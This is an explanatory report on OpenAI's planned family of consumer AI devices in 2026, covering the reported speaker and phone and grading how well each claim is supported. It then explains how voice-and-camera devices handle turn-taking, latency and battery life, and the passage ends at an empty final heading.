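# OpenAI's Device Family and the 2026 Race for AI Consumer Hardware

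## What OpenAI announced and what counts as an AI device

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, reaches its users through phones, computers and browsers that other companies make. It plans to sell its own hardware. On 29 July 2026 the technology journalist Joanna Stern published a video interview with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said "we are building a family of devices". He did not specify their form or price, and gave no date beyond "soon". OpenAI launched no product that day. The news was a few sentences in the interview, which runs for more than 21 minutes and spends about a minute and a half on devices, according to the chapter times in Video Highlight's *OpenAI President On Reinventing Computers*.

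### What Brockman said

After Brockman showed Stern how he works a computer by voice, she said this seemed to call for a new kind of device, and he agreed. When she asked about press reports of an OpenAI smart speaker, he neither confirmed nor denied them. In the fullest transcript, a Chinese translation published as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI总裁放出狠话* (2026), he replies that neither OpenAI's investments nor its thinking about custom chips centers on any single device. He adds that the company wants a range of devices that stays useful over time, in private life and at work. T3's *OpenAI's first device could basically be a ChatGPT-powered Echo Show* quotes his answer in English on whether the first device needs a screen, "we'll just have to see".

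Brockman was asked whether the devices would come out in 2026, and his answer that they would come "soon" would be just as true of a launch in early 2027. Sources differ slightly on his wording. T3 quotes him as saying "you should expect them soon", which the Chinese text fits. *OpenAI president says it's 'building a family of devices'* (Bonifield) has "you can expect them soon", and *Not just one* (Gangwar, 2026) puts "coming soon" in quotation marks. The date of the interview is more certain. *OpenAI president confirms a family of ChatGPT devices is coming soon* (Agarwal, 2026) was published late on 29 July, Pacific time, and the Chinese article of 30 July places the video's release on the previous evening.

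Stern had a ChatGPT voice assistant running throughout the interview, and when she asked what the new device would be like, Brockman passed the question to it. The assistant described a device that stays in the background, takes little effort to use, gives clear privacy signals, and is controlled mainly but not only by voice. Brockman said that sounded reasonable. In the 凤凰网科技 transcript, the idea of controls other than voice comes from the chatbot, so it is poor evidence of what OpenAI is building. T3 took it as a sign that the product will be more than a microphone and a speaker.

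### From the first talks to a court filing

The plan predates the interview by almost three years. In September 2023, Confino (2023) relayed a report in The Information that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had met Jony Ive, the former Apple designer, to discuss an AI device. By that December, they had recruited the engineer Tang Tan to lead the hardware work from LoveFrom, Ive's design firm, according to people cited by Fortune (2023). Tan was about to leave his post as Apple's vice president for iPhone and watch product design. The project then consisted of hiring people and developing concepts, some of them for the home.

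OpenAI began to talk about the work with Ive in 2024, according to Gangwar. On 21 May 2025, Altman and Ive released a video about their joint venture into hardware. Lovejoy (2025), in *The io device is mysterious and important*, found the video frustrating because it promised a completely new concept but gave almost no clue to what it was. The deal behind the video was OpenAI's purchase of io, Ive's hardware startup, for $6.5 billion, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices*. The merger closed that July. It gave OpenAI, which had no hardware product, a group of former Apple engineers, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI is building 'a family of devices,' Greg Brockman confirms* (2026). Tan, a co-founder of io, became OpenAI's chief hardware officer. In April 2026, a federal court barred OpenAI from using "io" for hardware while a trademark suit by a company called iyO is pending, MacTech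 (2026) reported, so the products will not carry the startup's name for now.

The plan for a "family" of devices also predates July 2026. Altman used the phrase "family of devices" with his staff in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In October of that year, Ive told an audience in San Francisco that his team had 15 to 20 compelling product ideas and was designing "a family of products". Altman repeated the point in a video interview on 18 December 2025, which The Star's *Sam Altman hints at the radical design choices behind OpenAI's upcoming devices* (2025) covers. Brockman therefore confirmed an existing plan and added little apart from the link to OpenAI's own chips.

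OpenAI had been a little more specific about timing in January 2026, when Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told Axios that the latter part of the year was the "most likely" time for news of a device. He did not promise that it would go on sale in 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026*, 2026).

OpenAI made its most formal statement of the plan in October 2026, in a filing in the lawsuit in which Apple accuses it of stealing trade secrets, a charge OpenAI denies. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) quotes the filing: "OpenAI is developing a new family of devices designed for the AI era." A company has more reason to be careful in court than in a video interview, so the filing is better evidence that OpenAI is working on several products. But the quoted sentence doesn't commit OpenAI to a particular product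 or date. Details of the products, a smart speaker first and perhaps a phone later, come only from press reports and analysts.

### Basic terms

In this report, an *AI device* is a consumer product that people use mainly by conversing with an AI model or having it act for them, rather than by opening apps. A clear example is the startup Humane's AI Pin, which owners wore on the chest and talked to. An iPhone with the ChatGPT app is not an AI device, because its owner still does most things through other apps.

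Many products are borderline cases. Cristiano Amon, the chief executive of the chipmaker Qualcomm, told Axios in January 2026 that companies were shipping around 10 million "AI-equipped" glasses a year, and that the rate would probably reach 100 million in 2026 or 2027. One reason to discount the forecast is that Qualcomm sells chips for such glasses. Another is that "AI-equipped" is a looser standard than the definition above, which glasses used mostly to take pictures and listen to music would not meet. A product can also become an AI device without new hardware. In late November 2026 MacRumors reported that Apple is building an agent that can use apps, and a phone that people operate mainly through such an agent would meet the definition even if it looked exactly like last year's.

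A *model developer* is a company that trains its own large AI models, as OpenAI and Google do. Its products are usually *assistants*, software that answers spoken or written requests, as Alexa does when someone asks whether it will rain. An *agent* is an assistant that also carries out multi-step tasks in other software. Brockman showed Stern an example on his own computer by asking ChatGPT aloud to look up his upcoming travel and check that no meetings clashed. The software searched a mailbox, read out a trip to Toronto with its recording sessions and dinners, built a small web page of the itinerary and opened it in the browser. OpenAI had added this voice control to its desktop app on 23 July, six days before the interview came out, so that office workers could direct agents by speaking, according to Fortune (2026).

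A *multimodal model* takes in other inputs besides text, such as sound, images or video. A person who photographs the inside of a refrigerator and asks what to cook is using one. Such a model is nearly a requirement for OpenAI's hardware. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Says 'Secret' Device to Usher in New Computing Era*, Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, explained the io purchase as a move beyond screens and keyboards to interaction by sight, sound and speech.

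A *platform owner* is a company that controls the operating system, app store or messaging service through which others reach users. When someone opens ChatGPT on an iPhone, the platform owner is Apple, which makes the operating system and runs the app store.

### What the five companies start with

OpenAI has models, a desktop app with a built-in browser, and a large audience. Brockman told Stern that nearly a billion people use ChatGPT every week and that perhaps two to three billion have tried it. The company has no phone operating system and no app store on the scale of Apple's or Google's, and it had not yet sold a device when Brockman spoke.

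Google is both a model developer and a platform owner. It trains the Gemini models, controls the Android operating system and its Play store, and sells phones and home speakers under its own brands. It is probably the only one of the five with a strong position in models, devices, operating systems and app stores.

Apple has the iPhone, the software that runs it and the App Store, but it is weaker in AI models. It trains some of its own and also built ChatGPT into its assistant, Siri, after announcing a partnership with OpenAI in 2024. Apple's lawsuit does not challenge that agreement, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026).

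Amazon already sells Echo speakers and displays for the home, which run its Alexa assistant. It also has its own AI models and a well-known online shop where it can sell the hardware. The Next Web says Amazon has spent a decade trying to turn Alexa into a platform. But Amazon lacks a widely used phone, so Alexa is mostly limited to the home.

Meta trains its own models and sells smart glasses and headsets. It owns the messaging platforms WhatsApp and Messenger but not a phone operating system, so its glasses depend on a companion app that runs on Apple's or Google's.

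### Two routes to the user

A model developer can reach people either by putting its assistant into products that other companies control, as an app, a website or a built-in feature, or by selling its own device. Selling a device is slower and costs far more, and the rest of this report is about what the developer gains by doing it.

ChatGPT drew nearly a billion weekly users without any OpenAI hardware, which is a serious argument for staying with other companies' products. But those users mostly type or speak a question and get an answer, and Brockman wants ChatGPT to act on their behalf. In the example he gave Stern, ChatGPT would find that a band the user likes is playing nearby and that tickets are on sale, pick the best seats, and, if the user has given it enough authority, pay. To do that on another company's phone, it would need access to the user's messages, calendar and payment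 details, a way to run in the background, and permission to act in a ticket seller's app. The phone's platform owner has some control over most of these.

According to MacRumors, Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, argues that OpenAI can deliver a full agent service only if it controls both the operating system and the hardware. He also argues that the phone is the only device that captures where a person is, what they are doing and whom they are talking to. OpenAI has not made this argument publicly.

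Some of Brockman's later remarks point the other way. In September he spoke to the technology analyst Ben Thompson (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, 2026). According to a Chinese summary by 卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个"在10万块GPU上训练的模型"，跨越了"应用门槛"*, Brockman said that until recently engineers had to write a separate connector for every program an AI was to use, and that many programs offered nothing to connect to. OpenAI's new model, Astra, can operate almost any software the way a person does. If an agent can use other companies' programs as they are, OpenAI has one less reason to build its own device. OpenAI can also still work with rivals' services where they allow it. On 27 October 2026 it added plugins that let ChatGPT read and manage Apple's iCloud mail and calendar, MacRumors reported. It is much less clear how far an agent could operate other programs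 on phones, where the operating system usually keeps one app from controlling another.

OpenAI also has a commercial motive for making a device that has little to do with what the software can do. *OpenAI's Ambitions Just Became Crystal Clear*, a magazine article from May 2025, describes Altman as trying to cut out the middleman. It draws a comparison with a family that has iPhones, a MacBook and an iCloud storage plan and finds it painful to switch to Android. A device that holds years of someone's habits and conversations would be just as hard to leave. That would benefit OpenAI even if the device did nothing a phone could not, though customers might reasonably see it as a drawback.

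Brockman's account of where the computing happens makes a new device harder to justify. He told Stern that agents' work is moving from the user's computer to the cloud, where it continues after the user closes the laptop, and that the laptop or any other device merely connects to it. If so, people can start a task from whatever device is nearest, which for most people is a phone they already own. A new device would then have to sense more than a phone can, be easier to talk to, or be allowed by its maker to do more without being asked. Humane relied on roughly those advantages with its AI Pin, which has since been discontinued.

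## The devices OpenAI is reported to be building

OpenAI has not published a specification, a price or a release date for any consumer AI device. In the trademark suit over the name "io", OpenAI and its co-defendants argued that their first hardware product was not aimed at iyO's niche audience because it "will not be an in-ear device" and "they have not announced any functionality". The judge quoted both statements in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), but was not persuaded.

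### The speaker

The first product will probably be a smart speaker with a camera. The Information reported this in February 2026, and Bloomberg reported more details in July and August.

According to one of The Information's sources, the camera lets the speaker take in its surroundings, such as the things on a nearby table. The same person mentioned nearby conversations, which the speaker would presumably pick up through its microphones. People could also buy things through the speaker, which would identify them by face, much as Apple's Face ID does on an iPhone. A phone usually has one owner, but anyone in the house can talk to a speaker, so it has to tell the account holder from a child or a guest before it makes a purchase.

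In July Bloomberg added that the speaker has no screen, runs on a rechargeable battery and has sensors besides the camera. Bloomberg's sources seem to have used "mobile" to mean that the owner can carry it around the house. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI's first device will be a portable speaker with a camera* (2026) quotes an example in which the owner takes it to the laundry room during chores, then to the kitchen for help with cooking, and later to a bedroom to play music. The speaker can also stay in one room, plugged in.

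OpenAI staff reportedly think of the product as a computer built for AI, meant to make busy people more productive. According to *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026), it would control appliances, play media, answer questions, respond to messages and give access to the rest of ChatGPT. Ordinary smart speakers already do most of this. The bigger difference is that the device would draw on personal information, such as its owner's emails. It would also become more proactive over time, according to *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). For instance, it might mention unasked that a flight in the owner's inbox leaves earlier than usual for a Monday.

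The device reportedly has mechanical parts that move on their own, which Bloomberg's sources said in July should make it seem alive. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares it with ElliQ, a companion device for older adults that Intuition Robotics released in 2022. ElliQ looks like a desk lamp, has moving parts, and starts conversations several times a day with a joke or a question. In August Bloomberg described a more practical purpose for the parts, which would move to show that the speaker is responding, while lights would come on when it is listening, as TechSpot relays in *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026). Without a screen or signals like these, owners couldn't tell whether the device had heard them.

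The lack of a screen is also the speaker's clearest weakness. In Brockman's example of an agent that buys concert tickets, the user would have to choose seats by ear, trust the agent's choice, or pick up a phone to look at a seating plan. OpenAI has not confirmed that the speaker lacks a screen. Brockman said "we'll just have to see" two weeks after Bloomberg's July report.

The August account described the speaker as a metal doughnut about the size of a hockey puck, easy to carry in one hand. Earlier leaks may well have been about the same object, though their description sounds quite different. MacRumors, in *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026), summarized them as describing a pocket-sized gadget without a screen, a "third core device" to go with a laptop and a phone. A hockey puck is three inches across and an inch thick, so a speaker that size would fit in a coat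 pocket.

The reported price has changed more clearly. In February two people told The Information that the speaker was likely to cost between $200 and $300. In August Bloomberg reported a range of $300 to $400. A metal case, a battery and moving parts could explain some of the increase, but the two outlets' sources may have known of different proposals. The later figure is also less settled than some headlines suggest. The Next Web's *OpenAI's first gadget is a $300 doughnut-shaped speaker that moves* reports that OpenAI has "discussed" that price, while MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Speaker Will Be Hockey Puck-Sized and Cost Over $300* (2026) presents it as a fact.

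The Information also reported, from more than one person, that the speaker would allow purchases by face recognition. 9to5Mac's and TechSpot's summaries of Bloomberg's reports mention cameras but not this feature. OpenAI may have dropped it, or Bloomberg's sources may not have brought it up. Until a second outlet reports it, it remains one of the weaker claims about the speaker.

The project appears to have grown. The Information reported in February that more than 200 people were working on devices. *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (Forlini and Herrera, 2026) reports that the hardware team had more than 400 employees by July, though the two figures may not cover the same group. A source also told Forlini and Herrera that OpenAI had finalized the design of the first device. If so, the details that Bloomberg published two weeks later are less likely to change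 than those from February, except for the price, which a company can set much later.

OpenAI's own descriptions fit this speaker, but they would also fit many other products, such as a pendant or a pair of glasses. Altman has called early prototypes "simple" and less distracting than a smartphone, and in November 2025 he spoke on stage of a device with "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life". A speaker that watches the room and reads its owner's email would match that description.

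### The phone

OpenAI has not said it is making a phone. The most detailed claims come from Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities. In April 2026 he wrote that Luxshare Precision, a Chinese company that also supplies Apple, was OpenAI's exclusive partner for designing and manufacturing the phone, and that mass production would begin in 2028. By May he expected it to begin as early as the first half of 2027. He estimated that shipments could reach 30 million phones over 2027 and 2028 if development went smoothly.

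Kuo also described the phone's parts, which Keverenge (2026) lists in *OpenAI's first smartphone could launch in 2027 with help from iPhone manufacturer*. The main chip would be a custom version of MediaTek's Dimensity 9600, made with a 2-nanometer process, one of the most advanced in chip manufacturing. It would have two processing units dedicated to AI, along with recent, fast types of memory (LPDDR6) and storage (UFS 5.0). The camera would mainly help the AI understand the phone's surroundings. These parts would suit a phone that runs a lot of AI on the device, and they don't quite fit Brockman's picture of agents that work mostly in the cloud.

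Kuo expects a phone partly because he thinks OpenAI needs to control the operating system and that smartphones will remain one of the best-selling kinds of personal device for the foreseeable future. The phone's operating system, price and appearance are unknown. Keverenge thinks a customized version of Android would be the natural starting point, since it already has apps.

In November 2026 several Chinese news outlets contradicted part of Kuo's account. National Business Daily reported on the 18th, citing a supply-chain source, that Luxshare was working with OpenAI on several products but had not agreed to assemble the phone, perhaps because of how it was allocating resources. Securities Times, also citing supply-chain sources, reported that the order had gone to FIH Mobile, a subsidiary of Foxconn, which assembles many of Apple's iPhones. In this version Luxshare still supplies components,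 as do two other Apple suppliers, Lingyi iTech and AAC Technologies. Cailian Press expected the phone to go on sale in late 2027 or in 2028. Keverenge, who summarizes these reports, notes that neither OpenAI nor Foxconn has confirmed the order.

Analysts base claims like these on information from suppliers. A phone contains parts from many companies, which have to reserve machines and materials long before production starts. An analyst asks people at these companies what a customer has ordered or told them to prepare for, and uses the answers to infer what the product is, its date and its volume. This can reveal a phone that the customer has never mentioned in public.

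It can also go wrong in several ways:

- A supplier knows its own part and its own deadline. It may have no idea whether the software is late or whether the customer is about to cancel the whole product.
- Customers often have several suppliers prepare samples or bids for the same job, and a supplier that expects to win may lose.
- The volume is usually a plan for how many units the factories should be able to make, drawn up before anyone knows how many people will buy one.
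- News of a large order can raise a supplier's share price, so some of the people who talk to analysts have a reason to exaggerate.

Kuo's forecast about Luxshare may be an example of the second problem. If the November reports are right, Luxshare, which Kuo called the "exclusive" manufacturing partner, will not assemble the phone. He may still have been right in April, since Luxshare may have had the job and given it up. The November reports are not strong evidence, because National Business Daily's source only guessed at Luxshare's reasons and Securities Times may have spoken to the same people.

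The dates are easier to reconcile. A phone that goes into mass production in mid-2027 could be in shops late that year, which agrees with both Kuo's May forecast and the early end of Cailian Press's range. A 2028 launch would roughly match Kuo's April forecast but make his volume estimate much harder to reach. Shipping 30 million phones between July 2027 and December 2028 would mean about 1.7 million a month, which is already a lot for a company that has never sold a phone. Reaching the same total by the end of 2028 would take 2.5 million a month if shipments began that January, or 5 million if they began in July.

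Bloomberg reported in July that OpenAI's longer-term plans include a mobile AI device capable of replacing the smartphone. This is some independent support for Kuo's view of OpenAI's ambition, but less for his details, because such a device need not be a phone.

### Glasses, a lamp and other ideas

There is little evidence for the other products. The Information's source said the family of devices would include a speaker and "possibly" smart glasses and a smart lamp. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026), which summarizes that report, states that OpenAI is developing the lamp but only considering the glasses. Neither product has a reported price, and nobody has explained what the lamp would do that a speaker could not.

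Bloomberg reported in July that OpenAI was developing roughly five products, including the speaker. It also reported that OpenAI had explored wearables, including a pendant, and was interested in home robots. A company can explore a product without deciding to make it, so OpenAI's interest in wearables and robots is weak evidence that it will sell them.

There were also reports in January 2026 of earbuds code-named Sweetpea. OpenAI has told the court in the iyO case that its first device is neither wearable nor in-ear. If that is accurate, the earbuds can't be the first device, but they could still come later.

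### The Codex Micro

OpenAI did sell one piece of hardware in 2026, the Codex Micro, a small keypad for people who use its coding agent, Codex. The keypad reached customers in mid-July, two weeks before Brockman's interview. OpenAI made it with Work Louder, a boutique keyboard company.

The keypad costs $230. It has keys that users can assign commands to, a push-to-talk control for speaking to the agent, and a dial for the reasoning setting, which affects how much work the model puts into a problem before it answers. Axios' *OpenAI launches a keypad for AI agents* (2026) calls it a niche product that OpenAI will offer only until it sells out.

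The Codex Micro is an accessory for software that runs elsewhere, so it is not an AI device in the sense used here. It shows that OpenAI can sell and deliver a physical product to a small audience with an experienced partner. It is a weak test of the harder things the speaker would require, such as making a camera that works in a dim kitchen or manufacturing a doughnut-shaped metal device consistently in large numbers.

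### When the speaker might arrive

OpenAI's public statements and court filings give different kinds of dates, some for when the company will show the first device and others for when customers will receive it.

- May 2025: A promotional video for the io deal included the line "We look forward to sharing our work with you next year". According to MacRumors, OpenAI's original goal was to ship the device before the end of 2026.
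- 19 January 2026: Chris Lehane said OpenAI was "on track" to unveil its first device in the second half of the year. He expected to have news "much later in the year", but he also told Axios that "we will see how things advance".
- 9 February 2026: OpenAI told the court in the iyO case that its first device would not ship to customers before the end of February 2027. It had not yet made any packaging or marketing materials.
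- 14 July 2026: Bloomberg reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI would unveil the speaker before the end of the year.
- 29 July 2026: Brockman said people should expect the devices "soon".
- Early August 2026: Bloomberg reported that the speaker would be released in 2027.
- 6 December 2026: There was still no report that OpenAI had unveiled the speaker or any other consumer AI device.

Lehane's statement and the February filing are compatible, because a company can show a product in December and sell it in March. The period Lehane gave ends on 31 December, less than four weeks after the last date in the list. If OpenAI shows nothing by then, it will have missed a public, though hedged, target from one of its executives.

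The February date is the firmest one available because OpenAI gave it in a court filing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's first AI device won't arrive until 2027*, OpenAI vice president Peter Welinder explained the company's decision to drop the "io" name in the same filing. However, February is only the earliest possible date, and the device may not arrive by March.

OpenAI also had a reason to stress that no sale was near. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped 'Io' Name* (2026), the company was asking the court to postpone a hearing from April 2026 to January 2027. A judge is more likely to agree if no product will be on sale in the meantime. This may explain why OpenAI disclosed a date at all, but it doesn't make the date false, and a false one would have been risky.

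The company also told the court that when it has products to sell, it will sell them on its own website. This does not rule out selling them through other retailers.

### How well supported each claim is

The table sorts the main claims by type of evidence. Claims labeled "Unnamed sources" range from details that two outlets obtained separately to a single remark that other outlets repeated.

| Claim | Grade | Who and when |
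|---|---|---|
| OpenAI is building a "family of devices" | Stated by OpenAI; also filed in court | Brockman, July 2026; filing in the Apple case, October 2026 |
| OpenAI would unveil its first device in the second half of 2026 | Stated by OpenAI, with hedges | Lehane to Axios, January 2026 |
| The Codex Micro keypad costs $230 | Stated by OpenAI; on sale | Axios, July 2026 |
| The first device is not in-ear or wearable | Filed in court | iyO case; US District Court for the Northern District of California and 9to5Mac |
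| The first device will not ship before the end of February 2027 | Filed in court | iyO case, February 2026; MacRumors |
| The first device is a speaker with a camera | Unnamed sources, two outlets | The Information, February 2026; Bloomberg, July 2026 |
| The speaker recognizes faces to approve purchases | Unnamed sources, one outlet | The Information, February 2026 |
| The speaker has a battery, moving parts and no screen | Unnamed sources, one outlet | Bloomberg, July and August 2026 |
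| The speaker is a metal doughnut the size of a hockey puck | Unnamed sources, one outlet | Bloomberg, August 2026; TechSpot |
| The speaker costs $200 to $300, or $300 to $400 | Unnamed sources who disagree | The Information, February 2026; Bloomberg, August 2026 |
| Glasses and a lamp may follow | Unnamed source, tentative | The Information, February 2026 |
| FIH Mobile will assemble a phone | Unnamed supply-chain sources | Securities Times, November 2026; Keverenge |
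| The phone has a custom MediaTek chip with two AI processors | Forecast | Kuo, May 2026; Keverenge |
| Mass production of the phone starts as early as the first half of 2027 | Forecast, moved forward from 2028 | Kuo, April and May 2026 |
| Phone shipments reach 30 million over 2027 and 2028 | Forecast, if development goes smoothly | Kuo, May 2026 |

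## How an AI device turns sound and images into an answer

If OpenAI sells a speaker with a camera, its owner might hold up a jar of pasta sauce and say, "This has been open for a week. Can I still use it?" The device has to detect that someone is talking to it, separate the voice from the kitchen noise, detect when the question is over, capture an image of the jar, and pass everything to a model that works out an answer and speaks it. Glasses and pins go through much the same steps. Failure at one step can make a device useless, even if it does most of the others well.

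### Hearing the question

A smart speaker usually waits for a wake word. A small program on its own chip compares the last second or so of sound with the chosen phrase and discards whatever doesn't match. Engineers choose how close the match has to be, and a looser setting means owners repeat themselves less but the television is more likely to wake the device. A button avoids both problems but needs a free hand. Glasses can also respond to gaze or gestures, though the research survey *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) lists false activation as a weakness of gaze and fatigue as a weakness of gestures. For speech, it lists noise and "addressability", the difficulty of telling whether the wearer is talking to the glasses or to someone else.

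Most of these devices have several microphones. The cook's voice reaches each one at a slightly different moment, and software uses the differences to favor sound from the cook's direction over the noise of the extractor fan. The software also subtracts the device's own speech from what the microphones pick up, so that people can interrupt the device while it is talking.

The pause after "a week" is harder to handle. Older voice systems relied on a turn detector, a small model that estimated whether the speaker had finished. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the detector in its previous voice mode relied on silence, so a brief pause or background noise could trigger an answer too early. In our example, the system would answer the cook after "a week" without identifying what had been open.

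*DuplexCascade* (2026) tested a system that collects speech in slices of 0.3 to 1.8 seconds before acting on it. Its turn-taking became more accurate as the slices lengthened to 1.2 seconds and less accurate after that, while the delay kept increasing. The developers chose 0.6 seconds as a compromise between accuracy and delay.

A detector can do better by using the words as well as the silence. If the cook interrupts an answer with "no, the other jar", the first few words show that the device should stop. *HiThink Turn* (2026) describes a module that acts on such partial sentences. In a test with interruptions, acting on them raised the share of successful responses from 89% to 98% and cut the average time to a decision from 3.38 seconds to 1.32 seconds.

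### One model or three

The first ChatGPT voice mode used three models. One transcribed the speech, a text model wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud in a synthetic voice. Each step began only after the previous one finished. The transcript left out the speaker's tone and pacing, so the text model could not distinguish a worried question from a casual one.

A speech-to-speech model takes in sound and produces sound directly, which preserves these details and saves time. OpenAI's second voice system, Advanced Voice Mode, worked this way but still depended on a turn detector, according to OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*. The third, GPT-Live, arrived in ChatGPT in July 2026 and has no separate detector. It is "full-duplex": it listens and speaks at the same time, and chooses many times a second whether to talk,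 wait, interrupt or call another program. In OpenAI's own comparisons, people preferred it to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*.

*DuplexSLA* (2026) found that open-source full-duplex models handled pauses very badly unless their developers had trained them specifically to do so. The commercial and open systems it tested also tended to mistake a listener's "mhmm" for an attempt to take over. None handled more than 40% of such cases correctly, compared with 98% for the DuplexSLA model itself.

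OpenAI has also brought back part of the old chain. GPT-Live handles the conversation, but when a question needs a web search or careful reasoning, it passes the work to a larger model, which at launch was GPT-5.5, and keeps talking while it waits. A fast voice model may not give the best answer to a question about food safety, for example. This arrangement also lets OpenAI replace the larger model without retraining the voice model. OpenAI has already updated the voice model too, and opened the new version, GPT-Live-1.1, to outside developers on 19 November, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026).

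### Getting a picture and choosing where to process it

To answer a question such as "What is this?", an AI device needs an image. It can take a picture when it hears the wake word, take one when the model triggers the camera, or film continuously. The model receives the picture as tokens, the small units of data that it processes and that developers pay for. More tokens preserve more detail. In Google's developer guide, *Media resolution*, the recommended setting for a still image uses up to 1,120 tokens, while a frame of ordinary video uses 70. Seventy tokens may be enough to recognize a jar, but probably not to read the date on its lid.

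OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*, the developer page for the July model, lists audio and text as inputs but not images. When GPT-Live launched, ChatGPT's voice feature still accepted images and uploaded files, but users had to return to an older voice mode to share live video or their screen. To build a device with a camera around GPT-Live-1, OpenAI would have to send the pictures to the larger model in the background. OpenAI also has a voice model that takes images, GPT-Realtime-2, but it came out in May, before the full-duplex design. Google is a little further along. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) announced a voice model on 2 December that also takes live video, and Google intends it partly for glasses.

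The device itself handles wake-word detection and most of the noise removal, because these have to run all the time and need little computing. The large model nearly always runs in the cloud. MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model that handles video and speech together, has about 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even stored at half a byte each, they take up about 4.5 gigabytes of memory. A good phone can handle that, but the necessary chips are hard to fit, power and cool in the arm of a pair of glasses. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), another survey, notes that smart glasses rarely work as self-contained devices. A common compromise is for the glasses to use a phone's processor and connection.

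### The reply, and what the device keeps

The model streams its answer as audio, which starts playing before the model has finished generating it. If some of the audio arrives late, GPT-Live's connection stretches the sound slightly to fill the gap, then speeds up playback to catch up.

During a conversation, the model keeps the recent exchange in its context, the limited amount of material it can process at once. When the context fills up, OpenAI's system condenses it and switches to a second copy of the model that has already processed the shorter version, so the user hears no break. The servers also turn the overlapping speech into separate written messages for the chat history and for OpenAI's analytics.

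Longer-term memory would be more useful to the cook, because a device that had seen the jar opened could correct "a week" to "twelve days". *ProactEgoMem* (2026) tests this ability on video from worn cameras. It divides the ability into capturing information before it disappears from view, tracking changes in an object's state, and tracking where objects are. The models it tested started too late, raised false alarms and failed to keep their records up to date. Outdated records could be worse than no memory, since a device that missed the cook throwing away the old jar would confidently answer about the wrong jar.

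### How long the answer takes

The owner notices the delay between the last word of the question and the first sound of the answer. People are used to a very short delay in conversation. In 2009, Stivers and colleagues compared questions and answers in ten languages and found an average gap of about 0.2 seconds. People can respond this quickly because they plan their reply while the other person is still talking.

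For a device, the delay is roughly the sum of the stages. *HiThink Turn* reports 0.16 seconds for its turn-taking model and 0.625 seconds for the complete response of a chained system, which leaves 0.465 seconds for everything else in the chain. Suppose that sending data to a server and back takes another 0.1 seconds, and that taking and uploading the picture takes 0.2. (Both are assumptions, and both vary a lot in practice.) The total is then

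0.16 + 0.465 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.925 seconds,

or between four and five times the human gap. A device that takes the picture while the cook is still speaking saves the last 0.2 seconds.

Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Live, began to speak after 0.39 seconds in Google's tests, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live With Faster Voice Responses and Live Translation* (Levytam, 2026). *Google speeds up Gemini AI ahead of smart glasses launch* (Rojas, 2026) gives 1.44 seconds for its predecessor, which Google had introduced only in September. If these figures leave out the time for the network and the picture, the same assumptions add 0.3 seconds to each, for totals of 0.69 and 1.74 seconds. That is a large improvement for three months, and most people would probably notice it.

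Opening a standard live audio connection also takes six round trips between the device and the server before any sound can flow, or 0.6 seconds if each takes 0.1 seconds. Uberti and Malkani describe a method that needs only one. The time saved matters more when a device wakes for a single question than in a long chat, although a device could also open the connection as soon as it hears its wake word.

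A question that goes to a larger model can take much longer. GPT-Realtime-2 can fill the silence with phrases like "let me check that", which make the wait less awkward but don't shorten it. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes five levels of reasoning, with the second lowest as the default so that the model answers quickly.

A model can also answer too soon. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) measures how far a model's timing differs from a person's at the same point in a conversation, so early answers lose points as well as late ones.

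Most of these gains don't require OpenAI hardware, since GPT-Live and the faster connection work in the ChatGPT app. An OpenAI device would mainly save the time a user spends washing their hands, finding their phone, unlocking it and opening the camera before asking a question.

### How long the battery lasts

A device's battery life in hours is its battery's energy in watt-hours divided by its average power draw in watts. *Meta Ray-Ban Glasses Pack Advanced Engineering But Poor Repairability* (iPhone in Canada, 2025) reports that the repair company iFixit took apart Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses in October 2025 and found a 0.96 watt-hour battery. Meta (2026) gives the capacity as 248 milliamp-hours, which is the same energy at 3.87 volts, a normal voltage for a lithium battery. A phone's battery holds roughly 15 times as much energy.

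The glasses' rated life is about six hours of mixed use, so they draw on average

0.96 watt-hours ÷ 6 hours = 0.16 watts.

To last a waking day of 16 hours, they would have to average 0.06 watts.

Continuous video drains the battery much faster. If the camera, processor and radio together draw an assumed 1 watt while streaming to a server, the battery would last 58 minutes. The glasses could stream for six minutes of every hour and still last their six hours if they drew no more than 0.067 watts the rest of the time. Glasses with a battery this small can use the camera when the wearer asks but can't stream video all day.

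Meta attributes some of its recent gains in battery life to better power management, tighter control by built-in software and frames with room for a larger cell. The battery chemistry did not change, which suggests steady improvement rather than a jump to all-day video. A speaker that is plugged in most of the time avoids the battery problem, which is one practical reason to start with a speaker.

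### What continuous video costs

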